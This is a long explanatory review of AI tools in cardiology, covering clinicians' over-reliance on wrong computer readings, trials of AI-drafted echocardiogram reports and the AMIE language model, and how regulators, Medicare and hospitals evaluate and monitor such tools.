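*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reviewed the records of 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom a computer program had diagnosed with one of these rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 patients, and doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors. Twelve patients received anticoagulants they did not need. The study was retrospective and covered only one program, so other software could do better or worse.

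Many clinicians say they distrust computer-printed readings of electrocardiograms. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study, several recalled being taught to ignore the printouts, and one called them "wildly inaccurate". One described the stress of seeing "STEMI" printed above a tracing on which no such heart attack was visible. The experiments suggest that distrust gives clinicians only limited protection against being influenced by a wrong printout. Ignoring every printout would also mean losing the benefit of the correct ones.

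Readers might be less swayed by a wrong diagnosis if the software offers several possibilities instead of one. In a small experiment, readers' accuracy rose to 70% when the software listed seven suggestions, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

Developers often hope that doctors will spot a model's mistakes if they can see an explanation of its predictions. Michigan Engineering describes a test of this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of patients struggling to breathe, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a model deliberately biased, for instance, to diagnose heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index. Half the clinicians also saw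 an explanation, a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With the biased predictions, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. It was 63.9% when heat maps accompanied those predictions, but the difference of about two points could be due to chance. A heat map can show that a model relied on the wrong part of an image, but the clinician still has to recognise the error and disregard the prediction.

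Written explanations can be more persuasive than heat maps without being more reliable. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. Written explanations alone led readers to rely too much on the model. Combining them with heat maps was the most useful option, perhaps because readers could compare the words with the image. Explanations did harm when their quality did not match the correctness of the model's answer, such as when a correct diagnosis came with a lot of incorrect reasoning.

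Another experiment measured how far explanations shift people's beliefs. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students made 15 diagnoses each with help from a model that was right 73% of the time. When the model's answers came with explanations, the students changed their estimates as if it were 88% accurate in the cases it got right and 79% accurate in the cases it got wrong. They trusted the wrong answers less than the right ones, but still more than the model's 73% accuracy justified.

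The timing of an explanation also seems to matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a study of skin disease in which clinicians did best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation. People relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment. A simple remedy is to have doctors record a provisional diagnosis first. That takes extra time, and skin photographs are very different from heart tests, so cardiologists would have to test the remedy themselves.

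### Drafts of echocardiogram reports

Echocardiography suits AI assistance because cardiologists already check measurements that someone else made. The sonographer who performs the scan usually measures the heart, and a cardiologist reviews the images and measurements before signing the report.

In a blinded, randomised trial published in 2023, researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles tested AI for this first step. They took 3,495 stored scans and had either a model or one of 25 sonographers trace the left ventricle and calculate the ejection fraction. Ten cardiologists then corrected the tracings without being told whether the model or a sonographer had made them. The developers had trained the model at Stanford, so the trial also tested it at a different hospital.

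| | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the result by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Correction moved the patient across the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average difference from the original clinical report | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

An ejection fraction of 35% is a common threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, so the second row concerns treatment decisions. The AI also saved the sonographers about two minutes of measuring per scan.

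In MDedge's *In blinded trial, artificial intelligence beats sonographers for echo accuracy* (2022), the cardiologist James Thomas questioned whether readers could have guessed which drafts came from the AI. They guessed correctly for 32% of the scans, wrongly for 24%, and had no opinion about the rest. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance, so they probably had little effect on the result. Thomas also noted that the trial took place at a single centre.

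A more serious problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Cardiologists changed the AI's figure by an average of only 2.8 points, but their final figures differed by 6.3 points from those another cardiologist had reported at the time of the original scan. If the first number had no influence, the two gaps should have been closer. A low rate of corrections can therefore mean that the draft is accurate or that the cardiologist accepted a plausible error. Comparing the final figures with the original reports avoids part of this problem, and there the AI's advantage was about one point, a modest improvement in consistency. No independent test established which figures were right.

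The later trial, AI ECHO INSIGHT, covered whole reports. Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* describes a plan to randomise 1,200 stored scans to a first draft by AI, a sonographer or a cardiologist. A different, blinded cardiologist would then finalise each report. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that these cardiologists could not tell the AI's drafts from human ones.

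In *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports that cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts. This met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. A one-grade difference in any of 15 items, such as how badly a valve leaked, counted as substantial, so the high rate of changes is less alarming than it looks.

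But the 49.7% combines drafts by sonographers with drafts by cardiologists. O'Sullivan quotes a Medical News Today interview in which Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist not involved in the trial, said the AI performed about as well as the sonographers and less well than the cardiologists. It was better at assessing how well the heart pumped, and worse at assessing narrowed aortic valves and pressures on the right side of the heart. Some of these errors matter more than others. If a draft understates how narrow a valve is and the cardiologist accepts it, the patient may get a replacement valve too late.

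The claim that AI halves reading time does not hold for hospitals where sonographers already prepare draft reports. Cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, against 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. But they took 274 seconds with an AI draft and 282 seconds with a sonographer's, so a hospital that already uses sonographers' drafts would save only 3% of its cardiologists' reading time. It might save more of the sonographers' time, and sonographers who work with AI may also tire less, according to the American Heart Association's *Harnessing AI for better heart health* (2024).

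The trial's design includes a way to reduce the anchoring problem. Syfrah's copy of the registration lists comparisons with the original reports and with a consensus of the trial's finalised reports. Agreement with the original reports was higher when AI wrote the draft. This result favours the AI, but Tadwalkar pointed out in the same interview that nobody knows whether the original reports were correct.

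### When the doctor and the model disagree

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements in PROTEUS, a British trial of software that reads stress echocardiograms. These ultrasound scans show how the heart moves under exertion. The software, EchoGo Pro, classified patients as at high or low risk of severe coronary disease. It rejected 26% of the 854 patients' scans because the images were too poor, while cardiologists found only 1% inconclusive.

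When the software and the cardiologist both reached a conclusion, they agreed 82% of the time. Nearly all of that agreement was about patients without apparent disease. Given how often each gave a positive result, they would have agreed 74% of the time by chance. The cardiologists judged about half of the 74 patients the software put at high risk to be negative, and they found signs of disease in 77 patients the software classed as low-risk. Some of these disagreements are a matter of definition, because the software looked for narrowings of at least 70%, while the cardiologists looked for any part of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress.

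Agreement was lower in patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease, the patients for whom a second opinion might matter most. Not every patient had a reference test, so the study can't show which answers were right.

Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. On average, they said they would need to be about two-thirds sure of their own diagnosis to disregard the tool's. Most said they would keep to their judgement and seek more evidence from further tests, a review of the data or a colleague. That is sensible, but each disagreement can then create work even when the doctor was right at the start. The answers were about imagined cases and may not predict what the cardiologists would do in practice, since the trainees in the electrocardiogram experiments may have expected to be just as independent.

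### Language models and complex cases

Language models can read a patient's whole file and write an assessment, so they can help with more than a single test. Google researchers and Stanford cardiologists tried this with AMIE, a language model adapted for medicine, on patients with suspected inherited heart muscle disease. These patients normally need a subspecialist, and subspecialists are scarce. In the first evaluation, general cardiologists assessed 204 patients from test reports and could revise their answers after reading AMIE's. Subspecialists judged the revised answer better for 64% of the patients and worse for 3%. But a second look at a case might improve an answer even without AI.

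A later randomised trial addressed this problem. Nine general cardiologists assessed cases from 107 patients, some with AMIE and some without. Subspecialists then compared the assessments without knowing which ones had been made with AMIE.

| | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 13% | 24% |
| Important content missing | 18% | 37% |
| Subspecialists preferred this answer | 47% | 33% |

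AMIE halved the share of answers with serious errors, but cardiologists who used it still made such an error in about one case in eight. Kaufman Hall's *Cardiologists’ views on AI-assisted clinical decision support* reports that the model's own output had clinically significant omissions in nearly 8% of cases. The cardiologists felt that the AI had helped in more than half of the cases and saved time in about half.

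The subspecialists graded written plans, and nobody followed patients to see whether their health improved. The cases came from one centre, and AMIE's developers took part in the trial. The gain was also measured in general cardiologists, who had room to improve in this field, so a specialist in inherited heart disease might gain much less.

Language models can mislead doctors as easily as printed readings can. Patel describes a trial in which doctors who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six general medical cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

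### Which doctors gain, and from what kind of output

Less experienced users can benefit most. The printed heart attack probabilities of the 1990s mainly changed the decisions of unsupervised junior doctors, and AMIE helped generalists with subspecialist work. In 2026 Mayo Clinic reported that novices with four hours of training could capture usable heart ultrasound images with AI guidance. But the fellows outside cardiology lost the most accuracy when the computer was wrong. A tool for beginners therefore needs either a lower error rate than one for specialists or a specialist to check the result.

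It also helps if the doctor can check the output. A cardiologist can see whether the outline of a ventricle follows the heart wall and can redraw it in seconds. A doctor who receives an alert about atrial fibrillation can usually find the irregular rhythm on the tracing. Doctors can't check an AI-ECG prediction of a narrowed valve this way, because people can't see the pattern the model detects. They can only decide whether to order an echocardiogram. For such models, a fixed rule about who gets an echocardiogram may work better than asking each doctor to decide how much to trust a score.

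Even a doctor who applies Bayes' theorem correctly will go wrong if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. EchoNext-Mini, for example, greatly overstated the risk of a narrowed aortic valve in Boston. A doctor who trusted its figures would order far too many scans, and one who had learned to distrust them might dismiss a patient who was at high risk.

False alarms have a similar effect, since doctors stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong. When a tool is nearly always right, the danger is instead that checking each answer carefully starts to feel like a waste of time. About one in 11 of the Swedish rhythm diagnoses was false, so a doctor could sign off ten in a row without meeting an error. Reducing false alarms should still help on balance, but it does not make the remaining errors easier to catch.

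### A test with planted errors

Researchers could measure how much a model's answer helps or harms doctors' decisions by using stored cases with diagnoses confirmed by a reference standard. They would randomise doctors to read the cases without the model, with its answer visible from the start, or with its answer visible only after the doctors had recorded their own. The doctors would see each patient's history and test, and would choose a diagnosis and a treatment. About one in ten of the model's answers would be wrong, including both real mistakes and errors planted by the researchers, so that doctors met errors about as often as they would in practice.

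To detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% on cases where the model's answer is wrong, each group would need about 390 readings of those cases. If every doctor read 100 cases, 10 of them with wrong answers, each group would need 39 doctors, and perhaps twice as many because readings by the same doctor tend to be similar. Each group should include trainees, general doctors and cardiologists. The team should also score the model alone on the same cases.

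The registered experiment *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* compares AI with and without explanations among physicians and medical students, and records whether they order more tests or consult a colleague. A trial at Columbia University, listed by Syfrah, gives cardiologists AI analysis in real time as they read echocardiograms. It should show whether the time savings found in a test on old scans also occur when cardiologists read new ones.

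In a trial of echocardiogram drafts, an independent panel should re-read a random sample of the finished reports without seeing any draft. The trial should count errors that would change treatment separately from one-grade differences. After a year, the doctors could read a set of cases without the tool to check whether they had lost any skill.

If doctors who recorded their own reading before seeing the model's answer kept most of the benefit and repeated fewer of the errors planted in its output, hospitals should set up the software so that doctors record their reading first. If doctors with the model did better than doctors alone but worse than the model alone, even when they had the patient's full history, there would be a case for letting the model decide some narrow questions, such as who gets a scan. If the model's wrong answers caused more errors than its right answers prevented,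 hospitals should not show doctors the output.

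## What regulators, payers and hospitals require before and after deployment

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union let companies sell heart disease models on evidence that the models are accurate, and generally do not require proof that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks. Much of the checking therefore happens after launch, but a single hospital rarely has enough cases, or a suitable comparison group, to tell whether a model still works.

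### Proof of benefit first, or accuracy first and tracking afterwards

People who want proof of benefit first can point to accurate tools that had disappointing trial results, such as the troponin software in RAPIDx AI. They also argue that trials are best run before a tool becomes routine, because afterwards doctors are reluctant to withhold it and its maker has little reason to pay for a study that could hurt sales.

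Others reply that patients suffer while regulators wait. A trial that counts deaths can take five years, by which time the company may have replaced the model. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, is inclined to agree. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that the agency's November 2026 plan sets a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, under which it would weigh the risks of AI against the delays and avoidable errors of present care. The agency would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence builds up.

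Delaying a test that works and adopting one that doesn't can both have serious consequences. The rough guess made earlier for EAGLE was that AI-ECG alerts prevent one death or heart failure admission per 2,000 patients. If that is right and 10 million patients a year could have the test, each year of delay would mean 5,000 deaths or admissions that the alerts would have prevented. If the alerts prevent nothing, the same 10 million tests would cost about $1.4 billion at Medicare's 2026 rate and lead to some 100,000 extra heart scans.

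American agencies are trying to collect evidence both before and after devices reach patients. In a pilot called TEMPO, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets selected companies supply digital devices for chronic disease before authorisation, while it studies how they perform. The FDA expects to pick up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and may waive its rules on research consent and ethics review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA Unveil a Digital Health Pilot for Chronic Conditions*. Medicare's proposed RAPID pathway would collect the evidence first. Makers of certain breakthrough devices would have to include Medicare patients in their studies and collect health outcomes that matter for coverage, according to the American College of Radiology's *RAPID Coverage Pathway Detailed Summary* (2026).

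### How a model gets onto the American market

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two products must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. If no comparable product exists, a company can use the De Novo route for a low- or moderate-risk product. The FDA reviews the product on its own merits and sets conditions for that type of device, and later products can claim equivalence to it.

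AI-ECG followed this path. In 2023 the FDA granted De Novo authorisation to Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in electrocardiograms. Within months the agency cleared a model for low ejection fraction in the same device category. Anumana, which sells this Mayo Clinic algorithm, tested it on stored tracings from about 16,000 patients and found a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%, close to Mayo's original results. The study did not test whether doctors act on the result.

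A company that changes a cleared model may need a new clearance. Since 2022, it has been able to avoid this by getting a predetermined change control plan approved in advance. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. For example, a company might plan to retrain its model every year and release the new version only if its sensitivity stays above 84% on a fixed set of patients.

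The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) told the government in February that the vast majority of authorised AI devices used fixed predictive algorithms, which do not keep learning during use, and that none used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The FDA has since published a discussion paper on how to evaluate generative devices before and after launch. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, asked the agency to build on existing rules instead of writing new ones (*Medicare Policy at the Crossroads*).

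### Software that needs no clearance

Some decision support escapes FDA review altogether. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took it out of the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
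- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

AI-ECG fails the first legal condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and so do models that read echocardiograms. A cardiovascular risk calculator that shows its inputs and formula could qualify. Troponin models are harder to classify because they can work from a number in the patient's record, but a doctor with a patient in pain can't retrace hundreds of decision trees.

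The fourth condition relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. The experiments with wrong electrocardiogram readings suggest that doctors often miss such mistakes, even when the tracing is in front of them.

The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics considered stricter than the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026). Companies still have to show that products needing clearance are safe and effective, but with less official advice on how to do it.

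### Britain and the European Union

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation. Its maker must get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that reviews the clinical evidence, and must keep collecting data after launch. Older products can stay on sale under transitional rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

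The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that need such a certificate, including standards for training data, automatic logs and human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed them to August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed applying AI requirements to medical products mainly through device law. Neither the Act nor these changes would require a company to run a trial with deaths as its outcome.

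In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a device may be sold, and it accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. British law still puts some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, which lets companies certify their own products, though the MHRA plans to move much of it into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

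The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then advises whether the health service should use a product. It requires stronger evidence for tools that could do more harm. NICE can also use an early value assessment to recommend a promising product for a limited period while hospitals collect the missing data.

In 2017 NICE recommended HeartFlow, software that estimates blood flow from a CT scan, partly because a model predicted that it would save money. In FORECAST, a later British trial of 1,400 patients, the software reduced invasive angiograms but did not significantly reduce costs.

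### What Medicare's payment rewards

HeartSciences, which sells access to AI-ECG models, says Medicare pays hospitals about $136 for each AI-ECG assessment in 2026 (Hodson, 2026). The company places the service in a payment group called APC 5734. The American College of Radiology's summary of Medicare's final rule confirms a rate of $135.93 for that group, but lists it beside 3D-printing services. The claim that AI-ECG belongs in the group comes from HeartSciences, which has a commercial interest in the market.

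For comparison, Medicare pays $220.60 for a stress test in an outpatient clinic, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). A stress test requires a room, equipment and staff, while analyzing an extra electrocardiogram requires almost no additional resources once the software is running.

In EAGLE, alerts produced about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. At $136 a test, that would be about $27,000 in software payments per extra diagnosis, excluding the cost of scans. The price could be reasonable if early treatment prevents expensive admissions, but Medicare pays the same whether or not the doctor acts on the result. Medicare also pays as much for testing a healthy 65-year-old as for testing a patient with swollen ankles, so a hospital earns the most by testing everyone.

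Medicare patients usually pay 20% of outpatient charges after meeting the annual deductible, according to Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicare Program* (2026). That would be about $27 for each AI reading, though many patients have extra insurance that covers it.

The contract between hospital and vendor also affects who profits from additional tests. If the hospital pays a flat annual fee, it keeps nearly all the payment for each additional test. Under a per-click fee, the vendor earns more each time the software is used. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* and Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) describe the payment rules Medicare proposed in July 2026. The agency recognized that a per-click fee could look like a cost but also encourage greater use of the software.

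Medicare now recognises software as a medical service but is still asking for advice on how to price it, according to Bettelheim. Discoveries in Health Policy reports that the proposed 2027 outpatient payment rule listed 36 billing codes as "software as a medical service", including electrocardiogram analysis, and moved 21 of them into temporary groups that roughly kept their 2026 rates. The proposed 2027 rate for APC 5734 was $152.43, according to ACR. Medicare issued the final rule in early November with a smaller general increase than it had proposed (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*).

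Manufacturers see underpayment as the bigger problem. AdvaMed (2026) argues that outdated Medicare rules keep useful tools from patients, and that the agency has spent eight years asking for comments while doing little. This argument has some merit, since hospitals have put administrative AI first because its financial return is more reliable, and they may never install a model that saves lives but earns them no money.

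Paying for patient outcomes would create better incentives, but outcomes vary by chance. If a clinic has 500 heart failure patients and a fifth of them enter hospital each year, the yearly total would range from about 82 to 118 by chance alone, so a clinic that prevented ten admissions might look no better than a similar one that prevented none. Medicare's ACCESS programme ties full payment for technology-supported chronic care to measurable health goals, such as lower blood pressure, which respond faster than hospital admissions. Another programme will reward specialists who detect worsening heart failure early, according to ADvancing States' *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*. Either programme could pay for the use of a good model without paying for each run.

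### When patients and machines change

A hospital can notice some problems without scanning anybody, by tracking how many tracings the model flags. If it normally flags 6% of 500 tracings a week, about 30, the count should stay between 20 and 40 in most weeks. If the count jumps to 50 just after the hospital installs new recorders, the recorders are probably the cause. Before switching, staff could record a few hundred patients on both the old and new recorders and compare the model's output.

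Checking accuracy is harder because it requires confirmed diagnoses. To detect a difference in sensitivity between 86% in one group of patients and 76% in another, a hospital would need about 240 confirmed cases in each group. If 2% of people have an undiagnosed weak heart, the hospital would have to scan around 12,000 people per group to find that many cases. Hospitals scan only some patients, so a routine audit by sex, age or ethnic group can miss even a large gap unless many hospitals pool their data.

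A hospital that finds a model's predicted risks are badly calibrated may not be able to correct them, because the vendor owns the cleared product's formula and the hospital can't change it. The hospital can sometimes change the score threshold for ordering a scan. Otherwise it has to rely on the vendor for a correction, and a predetermined change control plan that covers local recalibration would help.

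Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey and found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance in 2025 that recommends local testing and continued monitoring. Small and rural hospitals, which have the fewest staff to run these checks, may have to rely on the vendor's claims.

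### When a useful model makes its own predictions look wrong

Monitoring becomes misleading when doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model estimates the chance of a heart attack or heart failure admission within a year, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated for patients who get ordinary care. It flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. The average risk is 20% among the flagged patients and 4% among the other 9,000.

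Doctors treat 800 of the flagged patients, which cuts their risk by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. The treated patients have 120 events, and the 200 untreated patients have 40.

| | Predicted events | Events with ordinary care | Events when doctors use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged patients | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| 9,000 other patients | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Share of events among flagged patients | 36% | 36% | 31% |

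The model has prevented 40 events, but on the monitoring report it overestimates risk in flagged patients by a quarter and seems to catch a smaller share of the events.

Suppose the hospital tries to correct the error by multiplying the flagged patients' risks by 0.8. A man whose true risk without treatment is 14% gets a new estimate of 11.2%. If doctors treat only people above 12%, he loses the treatment and his risk goes back to 14%. Next year's report will show that the model underestimates risk in people like him.

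Errors found only above the alert threshold suggest that treatment has lowered the event rate, because a general change in the population usually affects patients on both sides of the threshold. This pattern is not proof, since a new recorder could also distort only the high scores. Hospitals could get stronger evidence by withholding the alert for a random tenth of flagged patients, under the same ethical limits as a screening trial. At one hospital, that would be 100 patients and perhaps 20 events, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 29%, too wide to distinguish a true risk of 20% from 16%. Pooling data from ten hospitals would narrow the interval to 18% to 23%.

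Models that detect existing disease face a different version of the problem, because each round of screening leaves fewer undiagnosed cases to find. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have an undiagnosed weak heart, and a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% reads everyone's tracings. It flags 172 of the 200 and 1,372 healthy people, so its positive predictive value is 11%. Doctors scan everyone it flagged and diagnose the 172. If 30 more people develop a weak heart over the next year, the model will find about 26 of them and flag nearly as many healthy people as before. Its positive predictive value drops to about 2%, although neither the model nor the machines have changed. Most of the false alarms would be for the same people as last year, so the hospital should stop sending alerts about patients with a recent normal scan.

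### How much evidence cardiology has

In *AI in cardiology*, Koltowski, Basza and colleagues (2026) graded studies published between 2014 and 2025. They assessed 972 articles and kept the 515 that went beyond internal validation.

| Highest level of evidence | Studies | Share of the 515 |
|---|---|---|
| External validation by the original team | 290 | 56% |
| External validation by an independent team | 103 | 20% |
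| Prospective study at several centres | 71 | 14% |
| Randomised trial | 20 | 4% |
| Review or meta-analysis of trials | 31 | 6% |

Reviews of trials outnumbered trials. The grades reflect only how a study was designed, so a large trial with a disappointing result ranks as high as a successful one. Only 35 of the 515 studies concerned treatment.

Poor reporting makes the evidence harder to use. Koltowski and colleagues found that 5.6% of the studies followed the TRIPOD reporting guideline and 44.7% stated whether their data were available. TRIPOD was never meant for trials, so the first figure is a little harsh. Three newer guidelines cover successive stages of research:

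- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) lists what researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model, including calibration and how the model performs in different groups.
- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) covers the first small studies of decision support with real patients, including how clinicians use the tool and what errors occur.
- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) covers randomised trials and asks for the software version, how staff entered the data and how they used the output.

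A paper can follow all of these and still describe a weak study. But readers can then see the weakness.

### AI agents that adjust heart failure drugs

ARPA-H, a US research agency, is paying companies to build AI agents that would manage heart disease between appointments instead of only giving advice. Its 39-month programme, ADVOCATE, starts with heart failure. Patients with heart failure need up to four types of drug, which doctors start at low doses and raise over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. According to Hodson (2026), only about 1% of eligible patients in large registries took target doses of at least three of these types, and 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no practising cardiologist.

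Atman Health, one of the funded companies, splits the work between a language model and a rule-based engine. The language model reads the records and talks to patients by phone or chat. The engine uses more than 9,000 written criteria to make the drug decisions. It records its reasons and always makes the same decision from the same facts, which makes errors easier to trace but doesn't prevent all of them. If the language model misses a high potassium result, for example, the engine will follow its rules but use incorrect data.

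Atman plans to run the system at one centre first without using its output in care, apply to start a clinical study at month 12 and seek De Novo authorisation within 24 months. That leaves too little time to measure long-term survival. An earlier measure is more reasonable here than for a screening model, because large trials have already shown that these drugs help people with a weak heart. The study would need to show that patients reach higher doses without more kidney injury, dangerous potassium levels or falls. It should compare the agent both with nurses who adjust the drugs by protocol and with usual care, which the registries show is easy to improve on.

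### Data that would settle the dispute

Regulators could start by comparing each authorised cardiac model's accuracy at clearance with its later effect on diagnoses, treatment and outcomes in trials. If the most accurate models usually helped patients, accuracy would be a reasonable test for authorisation. Too few models have been through such trials to tell, so regulators would have to ask for more trials, including from companies whose products already sell well.

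Medicare could get a more direct answer by randomly choosing which hospitals may bill for AI-ECG first. It pays for outpatient care at about 3,400 hospitals. To be paid, hospitals in the first group would have to offer every flagged patient a prompt scan. Without this requirement, doctors might respond as they did in EAGLE, and the benefit would probably be too small to detect. Under the earlier assumptions for prompt scanning, a trial of about 200 hospitals, each with 5,000 eligible patients, could show whether deaths and heart failure admissions fell over five years. This estimate accounts for similarities among patients at the same hospital, but not for diagnoses that the comparison hospitals would eventually make anyway, so 400 hospitals might be safer.

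The comparison hospitals would have to wait five years for the tool, a delay that supporters of early use want to avoid. But patients in the first group would have it throughout, and Medicare would learn whether to keep paying for it before the comparison hospitals had made it part of routine care.
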